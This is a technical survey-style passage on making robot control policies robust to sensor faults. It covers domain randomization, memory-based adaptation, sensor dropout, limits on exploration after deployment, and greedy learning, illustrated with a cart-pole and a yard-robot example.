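Let θ be the pole's true tilt, and let the sensor report θ + δ. A controller that holds the reading at zero holds the pole at θ = −δ, which is a real tilt of size δ. A tilted pole falls over unless the cart accelerates beneath it. If m is the pole's mass, ℓ the distance from the hinge to its center of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, the pole keeps a constant tilt when

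m · a · ℓ · cos δ = m · g · ℓ · sin δ

so the cart needs the acceleration

a = g · tan δ

At 10° this is 1.73 meters per second squared. A cart that starts from rest at the center covers a distance of ½ · a · t², so it leaves the track after

t = √(2 · 2.4 / 1.73) ≈ 1.7 seconds

The sensor shows a perfectly upright pole the whole time. With a smaller offset, the cart still runs off the track, but later. It stays on the track for ten seconds only if the offset is below 0.3°.

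A controller that also responds to the cart's position x can do better. Suppose that it pushes the cart with the force

u = k_θ · (θ + δ) + k_ω · (rate of tilt) + k_x · x + k_v · (speed of cart)

where the four k's are fixed numbers that make the system stable. When the cart has come to rest, the pole must be truly upright, both rates are zero, and the force must be zero too. What remains is k_θ · δ + k_x · x = 0, so

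x = −(k_θ / k_x) · δ

The cart settles at a distance of (k_θ / k_x) · δ from the center, with δ in radians. If that point lies on the track and the cart doesn't overshoot the end on its way there, the pole stays up indefinitely. The table uses an example ratio k_θ / k_x of 20 meters per radian. The second column repeats the case of the yard robot with correct beacons.

| Offset | Yard robot: extra distance | Pole, angle feedback only: time until the cart leaves the track | Pole, with position feedback: resting place |
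|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.02% | 5.3 s | 0.35 m from center |
| 5° | 0.4% | 2.4 s | 1.7 m from center |
| 10° | 1.5% | 1.7 s | 3.5 m from center, off the track |

A neural network has no fixed k's, but near the upright position a smooth network behaves approximately like this formula, with a ratio set by training. If the reward is the same anywhere on the track, training does little to make the policy respond strongly to position, so k_x may be small and the resting place far away.

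The yard robot's offset only turns its direction of travel, and the robot can stop at any time without falling over. On the cart, the offset causes a constant acceleration, so displacement grows with the square of time, and the cart must stay within its 2.4-meter limit. Walking robots are an intermediate case. They have to balance, but they can catch themselves with a step, and they usually have more than 2.4 meters of floor.

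### False readings and unfamiliar readings

A policy with a faulty sensor can fail for two reasons. It may respond correctly to a false reading, as the controller does when it keeps the reported tilt at zero. Or the readings may be so unlike anything in training that the network responds erratically, with actions that would be wrong in any situation. A success rate doesn't distinguish them, but how the robot fails may provide a clue.

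Schiavi and colleagues also tested their navigation policy with a fault-free scanner in unfamiliar surroundings, with doorways, narrow corridors and thinner obstacles. It reached the goal in 68 percent of episodes, about as often as with the rotated scan. With the rotated scan the robot drove into things, but in the unfamiliar surroundings it hit something in only 4 percent of episodes and ran out of time in the other 28 percent. A path planner that could freely override the policy reached 93 percent of the goals, so most of them were reachable.

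This suggests that the policy responded correctly to the false scan. Its training courses had obstacles at all angles, so a rotated scan probably resembled the ones it was trained on.

For the robot arms, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1,000 camera-shift cases with three policies, this time moving the camera before the first image. X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2 percent to 1.3 percent, compared with 12.4 percent when the camera moved mid-task. So the changed view alone was enough to make the policy fail. HiMem-WAM still succeeded in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 72.5 percent with the normal camera.

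With the camera moved from the start, X-VLA failed in 106 cases that it had solved with the normal camera and with the mid-task shift. In 74 of them, it never brought the gripper within 18 centimeters of the object. For HiMem-WAM, this happened in only 2 of 59 such cases. An arm that responds correctly to a slightly displaced image should reach just beside the object, so X-VLA's behavior looks more like an erratic response. With milder shifts, most failures of this kind occurred after the gripper had come close. But a large enough displacement could also send a correctly responding arm far from the object, so distance alone doesn't show that the response was erratic.

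In a simulator, an experimenter can test this more directly by building the scene in which each false reading would be true and checking whether the policy's action is good there. For the rotated scan, the experimenter would turn the obstacles by 15° around the robot and leave the goal in place. If the action is good in that scene, the policy responded correctly to a false reading. The test works less well for a network with memory, because there may be no scene that fits a whole series of readings. A simpler check is to reverse the sign of the offset. On open ground, a policy that responds correctly to false readings should then follow roughly the mirror image of its previous path, while an erratic policy might not.

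Zhang and colleagues left the X-VLA policy unchanged and cleaned up noisy and partly blocked images before passing them to it. In 300 cases, success rose from 40.7 to 47.7 percent, compared with 67.0 percent without a fault. The cleaned images were probably closer to the policy's training images, but software can only estimate what was behind the blocked part, so the remaining gap may be due to missing information as well as to unfamiliar images.

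Training a policy without a sensor shows how much the missing information matters. In *Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired*, Weiss, Chamorro and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated pedestrian guide to find a particular door. It succeeded in 74.9 percent of attempts with images, visible text and satellite position, and in 58.2 percent when trained without satellite position, a loss of about 17 points. Training with position errors of 25 or 100 meters gave about the same result as training without the sensor. Those policies were trained with the bad readings, so a policy that first receives them after deployment could lose more than 17 points.

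The dirty lens in the apartments seems to be such a case. The network that Wijmans and colleagues trained without a camera reached nearly all of its goals, though in other simulated houses and with different training. The robot with the dirty lens also had a correct position and heading, but it reached only 33.6 percent of its goals. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then trained it with rewards for about 166,000 steps in the test apartments, with the lens still dirty, and its success rose to 91.8 percent. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the apartments, but the robot evidently had the information it needed, and most of the original loss came from how the network responded to unfamiliar images. With the halved field of view, the same amount of training raised success only from 42.5 to 72.9 percent, perhaps because that camera captured less of the scene.

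## Can training prepare a controller for sensor faults?

The robot with the dirty lens regained most of its success rate after retraining with the lens still dirty. Engineers can try to get the same benefit before deployment by simulating sensor faults during training. If that works, the policy won't need more training after deployment.

### Domain randomization over sensor faults

The standard method is *domain randomization*, which trains one policy on many randomly varied simulations. The idea predates deep learning. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers added random noise to a robot's sensors and actuators during learning as early as 1995. For a compass offset, the procedure is:

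1. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws an offset δ from a distribution p that the engineers have chosen, for instance uniformly between −15° and 15°.
2. It adds δ to every heading that the policy receives in that episode, but computes the robot's motion and the reward from the true heading.
3. The training algorithm runs many such episodes, each with a new δ, and improves the policy's average reward over all of them.

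The objective is the average return over the faults,

J_DR(π) = E[ J(π, δ) ] ≈ (1/M) · [ J(π, δ₁) + … + J(π, δ_M) ]

where J(π, δ) is the expected return with offset δ, and δ₁ to δ_M are the offsets drawn from p. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, analyze this objective for simple linear systems and contrast it with older control methods that optimize for the worst case. With an average, a policy may do badly at a few offsets as long as it does well enough at the rest.

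The simulated offset has to stay the same for a whole episode. If the simulator drew a new one at every step, the policy would experience ordinary noise, which offers little protection against a lasting error. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations with random noise on the object's position. The policies' single actions showed some protection against a false position. Over a whole movement, however, all 15 policies followed a lasting offset more closely than their single actions suggested, and 8 followed it fully. A likely reason is that small steps add up, so an arm that covers only half the remaining distance to the reported position at each step still ends up there.

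The closest match to a randomized compass offset is an experiment with a real robot arm. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to push a peg into a hole. It shifted the hole's reported position by an error that stayed constant within each episode, and added separate noise at each step. In tests on the real robot, with a hexagonal peg and a clearance of 0.02 millimeters, the reported position was off by up to 3 millimeters. A policy that also received fingertip force readings succeeded in 38 of 45 trials, and one without them in 31. With errors of 2 to 3 millimeters, they succeeded in 11 and 7 of 15 trials, respectively.

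Both policies had trained with false hole positions, so the comparison measures the value of a second sensor, not the value of domain randomization. The samples are also small. The policy without force readings succeeded in only 10 of 20 trials in a separate test with no added error, so chance or differences between the tests must have affected the results.

### Why a policy without memory gains little

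Suppose that the yard robot has correct beacons, a faulty compass and a policy that looks only at the current observation. It intends to move by a vector u, but the compass offset turns the movement, so the robot actually moves by R(δ)u, where R(δ) is a rotation by δ. If δ is uniform over the whole circle, every direction of movement is as likely as its opposite, and

E[ R(δ)u ] = 0

The expected first displacement is therefore zero whatever action the policy chooses. The robot can even expect to lose ground. If g is the vector from the robot to the post, the expected squared distance after the first step is

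E[ |g − R(δ)u|² ] = |g|² + |u|²

which is smallest when the robot doesn't move at all.

For an offset spread evenly between −Δ and Δ, with Δ in radians, the average is

E[ R(δ)u ] = (sin Δ / Δ) · u

This points in the same direction as u. The factor is 0.99 for a range of ±15°, 0.64 for ±90° and zero for ±180°. On average, then, the robot makes the most progress by aiming straight at the post, as if the compass were accurate. Aiming a few degrees to the right would help when the offset is positive but do as much harm when it is negative. So after thousands of episodes with faulty compasses, the policy would steer across open ground much as it would have if it had trained with accurate ones.

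That is a good compromise for small offsets, because the detour is short when the beacons work. Domain randomization might still teach the robot to keep farther from walls, but it can't teach a correction when nothing in the observation indicates which way the compass is off.

If every episode starts from the same spot with the same first command, the robot's position after that command depends on the offset δ. A policy that sees its position could exploit this by learning to infer δ from it, but the method fails when the robot starts somewhere else.

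Fujinami and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the physics varies rather than the sensor. A controller must keep a number x near zero, and x changes according to

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + u(t)

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, x grows by 10 percent per step in both cases. A memoryless linear controller u = k · x turns the factor into a + k, which must lie between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1 this requires a negative k, and for a = −1.1 a positive one, so no k works for both. But the controller

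u(t) = −0.21 · x(t−1)

does. Over two steps, the uncontrolled system multiplies x by a² = 1.21 in either case, so a push against the older value always has the right sign. With this controller x eventually shrinks by about 15 percent per step, whichever system it is.

### What one remembered step adds

If the yard robot remembers its last position and command, it can try to drive toward the post and then use the beacons to work out which direction it actually moved. The angle between the two directions is δ, and the robot can correct its next command by that amount.

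Even an offset of 180° then adds only 2 meters to the drive. The robot drives the first meter in exactly the wrong direction, which leaves it 101 meters from the post, so it drives 102 meters in total. Without memory, it would move away from the post for half of all possible offsets.

Beacon noise makes a single short step less informative. If each measured position has a typical sideways error σ, the angle measured over a distance d is off by about √2 · σ/d radians. With σ at 10 centimeters, the error is about 8° after one meter and 1.6° after five.

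Engineers could write this calculation as a separate program, an option that belongs to the methods for finding and canceling a fault. Domain randomization can instead make the network learn something equivalent, provided that the network has access to the past. A *history-conditioned* policy receives a window of recent observations and actions:

a(t) = π( o(t), o(t−1), …, o(t−H), a(t−1), …, a(t−H) )

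A *recurrent* policy carries a memory m, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

m(t) = g( m(t−1), o(t), a(t−1) )

a(t) = π( o(t), m(t) )

After deployment, the functions g and π stay fixed. Only m changes, and this alters how the robot responds to a given heading. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes this kind of adaptation, in which the network's parameters stay fixed, from adaptation that updates them. Adapting this way requires no reward after deployment and no added random variation, because the robot gets the evidence it needs from ordinary driving.

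Theory and experiments both support the use of memory. Chen, Hu and Jin's *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proved bounds on how much performance a policy trained with domain randomization loses when it moves from simulation to reality. It found that such a policy can transfer successfully under mild conditions without any real-world training, and that memory is important for this. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reported that, in experiments, policies with memory handled greater variation in training and also did better on the real robot.

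Memory alone does not make a controller robust to false sensor readings. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), recurrent policies, which have memory, were not robust to false observations after ordinary training. They improved greatly after training against a second network that learned to choose the most damaging false readings. The paper tested deliberate tampering, but a policy with memory probably also needs training on accidental faults before it can handle them.

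The recent paper *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* describes a recurrent policy trained to handle actuation faults on the floating platform with eight thrusters. During training, the algorithm evaluates the policy's actions using a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the return. The critic received the true condition of every thruster, but the policy received only its normal observations. With four faulty thrusters, the policy succeeded in 70.2 percent of attempts, compared with 4.8 percent for a policy trained without failures and 82.4 percent for one given the thrusters' true condition. The 65-point gain over the policy trained without failures comes from fault training, memory and the informed critic together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

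Memory helps only if the history contains evidence of the fault. Under dead reckoning it contains none, so training cannot teach a policy to infer δ from it.

### Training with a sensor switched off

If a policy has never used a compass, a faulty compass can't mislead it. Researchers have studied policies without a compass in *PointGoal navigation*, the task in which the simulated apartment robots had to drive to given coordinates. When a robot receives its exact position and heading, the task is almost solved. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (Datta, Maksymets and colleagues, 2020) cites a success rate of 99.6 percent.

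Simply removing these inputs and retraining the network works badly. In *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (Grande, Batra and Wijmans, 2021), a robot retrained this way succeeded in only 11 percent of episodes. It usually got close to the goal but stopped in the wrong place, because it had not learned to keep track of its position.

Grande and colleagues therefore used the missing sensors as teachers. Their network had to predict its own position and heading from depth images, and the training algorithm corrected these predictions with the true values. The policy used the predictions to work out where the goal was. The network also received the true position and heading through an *information bottleneck*, which charged it for using them:

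J = J_task − β · E[ D_KL( p(Z | G, S) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

J_task is the usual training objective. G is the goal's position relative to the robot, computed from the true readings, and S is the network's memory. Z is a random signal that may carry information about G and S. D_KL measures how far the distribution of Z departs from pure noise, N(0, I), and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. After training, the researchers replaced Z with pure noise.

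With no position sensor or compass, the resulting robot stopped within 36 centimeters of its goal in 75 percent of episodes. Most of the improvement came from practice in predicting its position and heading. The bottleneck mainly shortened training, by 10 to 20 million steps out of 300 million.

Adding realistic noise to the depth images and the robot's movements reduced success to 26.7 percent. On the test set of a public competition, the success rate was 16.3 percent, but another entry that estimated its motion from camera images reached 71.7 percent. The method, rather than the missing sensors, therefore caused much of the shortfall.

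A less drastic option is *sensor dropout*, which hides a sensor during only part of training. *MEMBOT* (2025) found few studies that focused on it, but several appeared in 2026. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested it on a real two-armed robot with tasks such as folding a towel and closing a zipper. Their method estimates which input the network relies on most and usually hides that one. It also adds a term to the objective that rewards relying on all inputs more evenly. They then blanked all three cameras at random for 10 percent of the robot's planned movements. An ordinary policy fell from 14 successes in 30 trials to 2, while the policy trained with dropout succeeded in 15 of 30 both with and without the interruptions.

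A controller copes better with sensor loss when it has spare sensors. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), a navigation policy suddenly lost camera coverage mid-run. It still succeeded 74 percent of the time when it started with two cameras, 85 percent with three and 92 percent with four.

With dropout, the network can learn to switch to other information when a sensor's readings are missing. A compass with an offset still supplies readings, so the policy may rely on the false heading as much as before, unless another program detects the fault and hides the compass readings from the policy.

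Some evidence suggests that dropout also helps with false readings. *La-JEPA* (2026) compared two ways of training a simulated robot arm. When training hid only the wrist camera, the arm succeeded in 11.4 percent of tests with shifted camera views. When training could hide either camera, it succeeded in 43.8 percent, still less than half. Hiding a camera is not the same as moving it, but the second policy presumably relied less on any single view.

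### Faults outside the training family

One weakness of domain randomization is that somebody has to choose p. Schoepp and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that prepare a robot for a known range of changes, because real failures may be unpredictable and too varied to fit within that range.

It is hard to predict how quickly performance will fall outside the training range. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) describes a robot that follows written directions and was trained with varied camera angles. When the camera was tilted 20° further down than in training, the policy kept 89 percent of its normal success rate. It kept 71 percent when the field of view was 20° narrower than in training, and 23 percent when it was 20° wider. This policy also received the true camera settings as an input, which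 a robot with an unnoticed fault would not have.

Training on a broad family of simulated faults may also prepare a controller for real faults that nobody listed. This is plausible when different causes have the same effect. For example, bent wheels that pull to one side create the same mismatch as a compass offset, and if the beacons work, the same steering correction fixes both. A policy trained only on compass offsets might therefore handle bent wheels. The motor magnet is a harder case, because an offset inferred while driving east would be wrong after the robot turned west, until new movements corrected the policy's memory.

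*Learn-to-Recover*, by Fei, Tu and colleagues, offers some of the most direct evidence. They trained a network to correct the motor commands of a drone's autopilot. In each faulty training episode, one motor signal or sensor reading was stuck at a random value. They then tested the network in simulation with other faults, in which readings were set to zero, offset by a constant, or multiplied by a factor. When 32° was added to the roll angle reading, the drone stayed within 5.5 centimeters of its target, whereas two conventional fault-tolerant controllers let it drift more than 20 meters.

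The network had no memory, but each observation also contained the drone's position error, speed, turning rate and motor commands, so the other readings could reveal the false one. The averaging argument doesn't apply when a single observation contains such clues.

But the offset may not have been a new fault for the network. A hovering drone is almost level, so adding 32° produces a reading of about 32°, and the false angles in training had ranged from 30° to 40°. When the reading was zero, which is outside that range, the network's typical position error rose to 15 centimeters, compared with less than half a centimeter for one of the conventional controllers. The network also did worse than that controller when the gyroscope reading was ten times too high. On the real drone, the researchers tested only mild motor and gyroscope faults.

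Broader training may extend the range much further. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a walking policy trained on many different computer-generated two-legged and four-legged robots, some with wheels. Its memory is several orders of magnitude longer than the few hundred milliseconds typical of earlier policies, and can include previous attempts. The policy controlled real robots that it had never trained on, without changing its parameters. The researchers expect such a policy to keep working after the loss of a limb. But these are changes to the body, and they don't show that the policy would also cope with false sensor readings.

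### The cost of caution

Training a controller for sensor faults can make it perform worse when the sensors work. The tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that training over a wide range of conditions favors actions that work tolerably in many of them over actions that are precise in one. It recommends measuring what can be measured and randomizing only the remaining uncertainty. Engineers can apply this advice to differences between the simulator and the robot, but they can't measure a fault that hasn't happened yet.

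Suppose a robot with a compass succeeds in 99 percent of runs when the compass works and 20 percent when it is faulty, while a second robot never uses a compass and succeeds in 75 percent of runs. The second robot is better overall only if the compass is faulty in more than 30 percent of runs. The calculation changes if a failed run means a collision with a person rather than a late arrival.

Hiding inputs during training has had widely varying effects on performance. When Shikada and colleagues hid a randomly chosen input instead of the one the network relied on most, their robot succeeded in 4 of 30 trials with all sensors working. That version also lacked the term that encouraged the network to rely on its inputs evenly, so the random choice may not fully explain the poor result. In *CroSTAta* (2025), hiding images improved one network design but reduced the performance of two others by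 3.0 and 4.4 percent.

Hiding inputs during training sometimes doesn't reduce performance. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) reports that training with hidden inputs was slower at first but reached equal or slightly higher scores in six simulated driving and navigation tasks. In *SLA* (2026), hiding a robot arm's own joint readings in a quarter of the training samples raised average success from 38.1 to 79.2 percent, though no sensor was faulty in the tests. The researchers suggest that the network had been memorizing which joint positions go with which movements instead of responding to the scene. Hiding the readings more often raised success less, to 53.9 percent when they were hidden half of the time and 56.7 percent when they were always hidden.

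The mix of training episodes also affects how cautious the controller becomes. Fei and colleagues left a quarter of their episodes free of faults so that the network would learn not to disturb normal flight. The other three quarters had faults, a far higher rate than on any real drone. That gives the network enough practice with faults, but it also weights the average that training optimizes toward episodes where caution helps.

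A policy with memory can avoid part of this compromise, because it can drive normally until its movements stop matching its commands. It still has to learn to do this in training, and that doesn't always work. Domain randomization failed in a cart-pole test that also included methods for learning to adapt from a few trials.

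## What does a ban on random exploration rule out?

No training program covers every fault, so a robot may have to keep learning after deployment. A ban on random exploration rules out the usual way of comparing actions, but a robot can sometimes learn without exploring randomly.

### Why reinforcement learning varies its actions

Many algorithms follow the *policy gradient*. They estimate how the expected return J would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that raises J. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, study the common case in which the policy computes an action μ(o) and adds random noise ε to it:

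a = μ(o) + ε

The noise averages zero, and the algorithm draws it anew at every step. The estimated gradient is then

∇J ≈ average over N runs of Σₜ γᵗ · r(t) · [ ∇ log π(a(0) | o(0)) + … + ∇ log π(a(t) | o(t)) ]

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o. Each ∇ log π term is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. The formula weights it by the rewards that followed, so actions with better results become more likely.

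The formula becomes simpler if the policy has a single adjustable number μ, takes one action per run, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ:

∇J ≈ average over N runs of r · (a − μ) / σ²

Suppose the yard robot's beacons are correct but its compass is off by 15° in an unknown direction. In each run, the robot drives 10 meters at an angle a to the right of where its compass places the post. The reward is how many meters closer it gets to the post. If the compass reads 15° too high, the reward is 10 · cos(15° − a). If it reads 15° too low, the reward is 10 · cos(15° + a).

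The best action could be 15° to the right or 15° to the left. With a = 0 the robot gains 9.66 meters in either case, and repeating the run gives the same result. In the formula, a − μ and σ are both zero, so the estimate is 0/0.

Now let σ be 5°, and suppose that two runs happen to use +5° and −5°. If the compass reads too high, the rewards are 9.85 and 9.40 meters, and the estimate is

½ · [ 9.85 · 5 + 9.40 · (−5) ] / 25 = 0.045 meters per degree

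The positive sign means the robot should steer further right. If the compass reads too low, the two rewards are swapped and the sign is negative.

Smaller variations are safer but make the comparison harder. With a typical beacon error of 10 centimeters, each measured gain is off by about 14 centimeters. The two rewards differ by 45 centimeters at ±5° but by only 9 centimeters at ±1°, so the robot would need about 25 times as many runs for an equally clear result. Montenegro and colleagues also warn that too little noise can slow learning severely or leave it stuck at a poor solution.

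The robot needs this comparison only because the algorithm uses nothing except the reward and ignores the direction of motion that the beacons reveal.

### Why operators forbid it

According to Montenegro and colleagues, controllers with random actions typically fail to meet the reliability, safety and traceability standards of applications such as autonomous driving and industrial plants. Engineers therefore usually train a policy with noise and deploy it without the noise. The deployed policy takes the same action whenever it receives the same observation.

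Exploration noise can damage the robot or hurt someone. A steering error of 5° moves the yard robot 87 centimeters sideways over ten meters, which is harmless on open ground but enough to hit a parked car. A sensor fault adds to the danger, because the robot may already be off course and its obstacle-avoidance software may depend on the faulty sensor.

The people at risk may also gain nothing from the experiment. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) make this point about online services in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, where the current user bears the burden of exploration and mostly later users benefit. In the yard, a pedestrian would bear the risk so that the robot could drive better later.

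Finally, a simulator can instantly return a fallen robot to the start, but in the real yard someone has to fetch it from the ditch, and a broken robot cannot make another attempt.

### Further training can make a policy worse

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) took policies trained in simulation and trained them further on three real robots, in more than 100 runs. A Franka arm had to find and lift a cube, a four-legged Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park. All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the real robots.

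Ordinary further training can make such a policy lose what it has learned. The critic, the network that predicts returns, learned in the simulator, so it overestimates some returns on the real robot. The next update makes the overrated actions more likely. These actions take the robot into situations where the critic has even less data, so its errors grow in what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral".

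They demonstrated the whole process on a simulated race car with slightly altered physics, where the critic's predictions became far too high as performance fell. For the real robots, they reported only the effect on performance. When the algorithm updated the policy as often as the critic and with the same learning rate, training was unstable and did not improve any of the three robots.

Their analysis gives an approximate limit on how far the critic's error distorts one policy update:

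distortion ≤ β · C · q^M · e

Here e is the critic's error, and each critic update multiplies it by q, which is below 1. M is the number of critic updates before the policy changes, β is the policy's learning rate, and C measures how strongly critic errors affect the policy update. If q is 0.95, for example, 36 percent of the error remains after 20 critic updates.

As and colleagues therefore updated the policy only once per 20 critic updates and lowered its learning rate. They also kept data from earlier training or first ran the unchanged policy for a few episodes. Without those first episodes, the performance of the Go1 and the race car dropped noticeably, but the arm still learned well. With the full method, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes.

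The robots' sensors were intact, and the mismatch came from the simulator's physics and artificial camera images. A sensor fault also changes the data abruptly, so it could plausibly start the same spiral. The fault may also make the reward wrong, which a better update schedule can't correct.

As and colleagues point out that unsafe exploration could happen in simulation instead of on a real robot learning from scratch. Their own real-world training still needed people to reset the robots and keep them safe. An operator could confine all risky trials to such a controlled phase before deployment. This works for differences between the simulator and the robot because they are already present in the test hall. But if a compass bracket slips three months later, the operator must bring the robot back for another controlled phase or find a way to adapt it in the yard.

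### Four grades of permission

Operators can allow more than normal driving without allowing random actions. Each row of the table includes the permissions above it.

| Permission | What the robot may do | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Task actions only | Take the action that it currently estimates to be best for the task | Drive to the post as usual |
| Fixed probes | Also make short, bounded movements that engineers chose in advance | Drive one slow circle in an empty corner |
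| Tested behaviors | Also try whole controllers that engineers tested beforehand, at least in simulation | Make one run steering 15° to the right of the compass direction |
| Action noise | Also vary individual actions at random | Make random turns on the way to the post |

A ban on random exploration rules out adding noise to the robot's actions or, at the start of each run, to the policy's parameters. Montenegro and colleagues analyze both methods. With parameter noise, the robot behaves consistently within a run, but nobody has tested the controller it is running.

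The grades restrict how the robot moves but not what it computes. A robot permitted to take only task actions may still record data and change its policy, as long as it always takes the action it currently estimates to be best. The grades are also only a rough scale of danger, because a tested gait can make a damaged robot fall when a little noise would not.

### Trying whole behaviors after damage

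*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known trials of tested behaviors. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined its gait. Before deployment, a program simulated millions of gaits and kept about 13,000 good ones in a map, sorted by how long each leg touches the ground. The map also stored each gait's predicted speed, with low confidence because the real robot had not yet tried the gait.

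After damage, the robot followed these steps:

1. It chose a gait that the map predicted to be fast or whose speed was still uncertain.
2. It walked with that gait and measured its speed with a depth camera.
3. It corrected the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. It repeated this until a measured speed exceeded 90 percent of the best remaining prediction.

Correcting the predictions for similar gaits together saves time. If a gait that relies on the missing leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg, so it does not need to try them all. Searching the 36 numbers directly, without the map, did not find a working controller.

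Cully and colleagues damaged a walking robot by shortening a leg, cutting power to one, or removing one or two. The damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 meters per second to between 0.03 and 0.05. After adapting, which typically took about a minute and eight trials, the robot walked at 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second.

They also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. In one, a joint was permanently offset by 45°. This is mechanical damage, but it displaces the arm much as an offset in the joint's sensor would. The arm usually needed less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials to find a way to reach its target.

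The same idea would resolve the yard robot's uncertainty about the compass. Suppose it has a set of controllers that steer 15°, 30° and so on to either side of the compass direction. On its first run, it follows the compass direction exactly and gains 9.66 of 10 meters. On its second, it steers 15° to the right. It gains the full 10 meters if the compass reads too high and 8.66 if it reads too low, and it can work out from either result which controller to use.

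The method requires a correct measurement of performance. The depth camera could still provide one after damage to the legs, but faulty beacons could not.

### When acting on the best estimate gets stuck

A robot allowed to take only task actions can still use *greedy* learning, in which it estimates from all its data which option is best, uses that option, and updates the estimate.

Greedy learning can stop too early. Suppose the yard robot has two docking programs, which succeed in 90 and 60 percent of runs, and tries each once. There is a 6 percent chance (0.1 × 0.6) that the better program fails and the worse one succeeds. The better program then has a recorded success rate of zero. The worse program has succeeded once, so its rate can never fall to zero, and the robot keeps using it forever.

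Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when this can happen. They assume a finite number K of options and a finite, known list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function has a single best option, and the measured rewards contain independent, normally distributed noise. The greedy learner finds the function that best fits its data and takes that function's best option.

The learner can get stuck if the list contains a *decoy*. This is a false reward function whose best option is not truly the best, but earns exactly the reward that the false function predicts. If the learner starts with one trial of each option, there is a positive, though possibly very small, probability that it will choose the decoy's option in every later round. Without a decoy, the total reward lost by round t is at most

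T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

where T₀ is the number of initial trials and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the true reward of an option and its reward under another function on the list. The loss per round then shrinks toward zero.

A robot can mistake a compass offset for wheel slip. Suppose the compass reads 15° too high, but the robot's list of possible faults also includes a correct compass with wheels that slip by 3.4 percent. If the wheels slip, driving straight by the compass is best and gains 9.66 of every 10 meters. With the faulty compass, driving straight also gains 9.66 meters, but steering 15° to the right would gain all 10. Once the robot concludes that its wheels slip, it keeps driving straight, and every drive is consistent with that explanation.

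Here an additional observation can replace exploration. Slivkins and colleagues extend their result to learners that receive observations along with rewards, including in episodic reinforcement learning. A decoy must then match both the observations and the rewards. A slipping wheel and a compass offset both slow the robot's progress, but the offset also moves it to the left of its reported heading. If the robot uses its beacon positions to check its direction of motion, wheel slip is no longer a decoy. The extension still assumes that the learner observes its reward, so it doesn't cover dead reckoning, where the robot has no correct measure of its progress.

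Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a similar problem in which the action can take any value. Their learner chooses an action x and observes y = f(x, θ) + noise, where θ is an unknown number. It estimates θ by least squares and chooses the next x as if the estimate were exact. They prove that the estimates can, with positive probability, settle on a wrong value, an outcome they call *incomplete learning*.

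An action can be uninformative. If y = θ · x + noise and the learner chooses x = 0, it measures only noise, whatever θ is. Any rule that leads the learner to choose x = 0 therefore keeps it from collecting data that could correct its estimate of θ.

Keskin and Zeevi also prove that a learner can avoid this trap without forced exploration, in a fairly general class of problems, by limiting how much past data it uses. This is useful when θ drifts, because old data came from a sensor that has since changed. But their model has one unknown number and one action, far fewer than a neural network controlling a robot has.

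### When ordinary variation is enough

A robot's surroundings can provide the variation that its policy lacks. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove this for a learner with two options in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*. Before each choice, the learner receives a list of numbers x describing the conditions, such as slope and wind. Choosing option i gives a reward of xᵀβᵢ plus noise, where βᵢ is an unknown list of weights.

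The theorem assumes that the conditions are bounded, come independently from the same distribution each time, and rarely make the two options almost equally good. The essential assumption is *covariate diversity*. For some λ₀ above zero and every vector u,

λ_min( E[ x xᵀ · 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. A greedy learner takes the first option when xᵀu is positive, where u is the difference between its two estimated lists of weights. The assumption means that, however wrong its estimates are, the conditions in which it takes each option still vary in every direction, so it keeps collecting the data it needs to correct the estimates.

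Suppose x is the slope of the ground, spread evenly from −1 for the steepest descent to 1 for the steepest climb, and that one motor program works better uphill and the other downhill. If the robot has them the wrong way round at first, it will use each program on half of the slopes, measure poor results, and correct its estimates. Under the theorem's assumptions, the total reward lost by time T grows no faster than log T, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) also reports that greedy learning almost matches the best possible average performance when the data are diverse enough.

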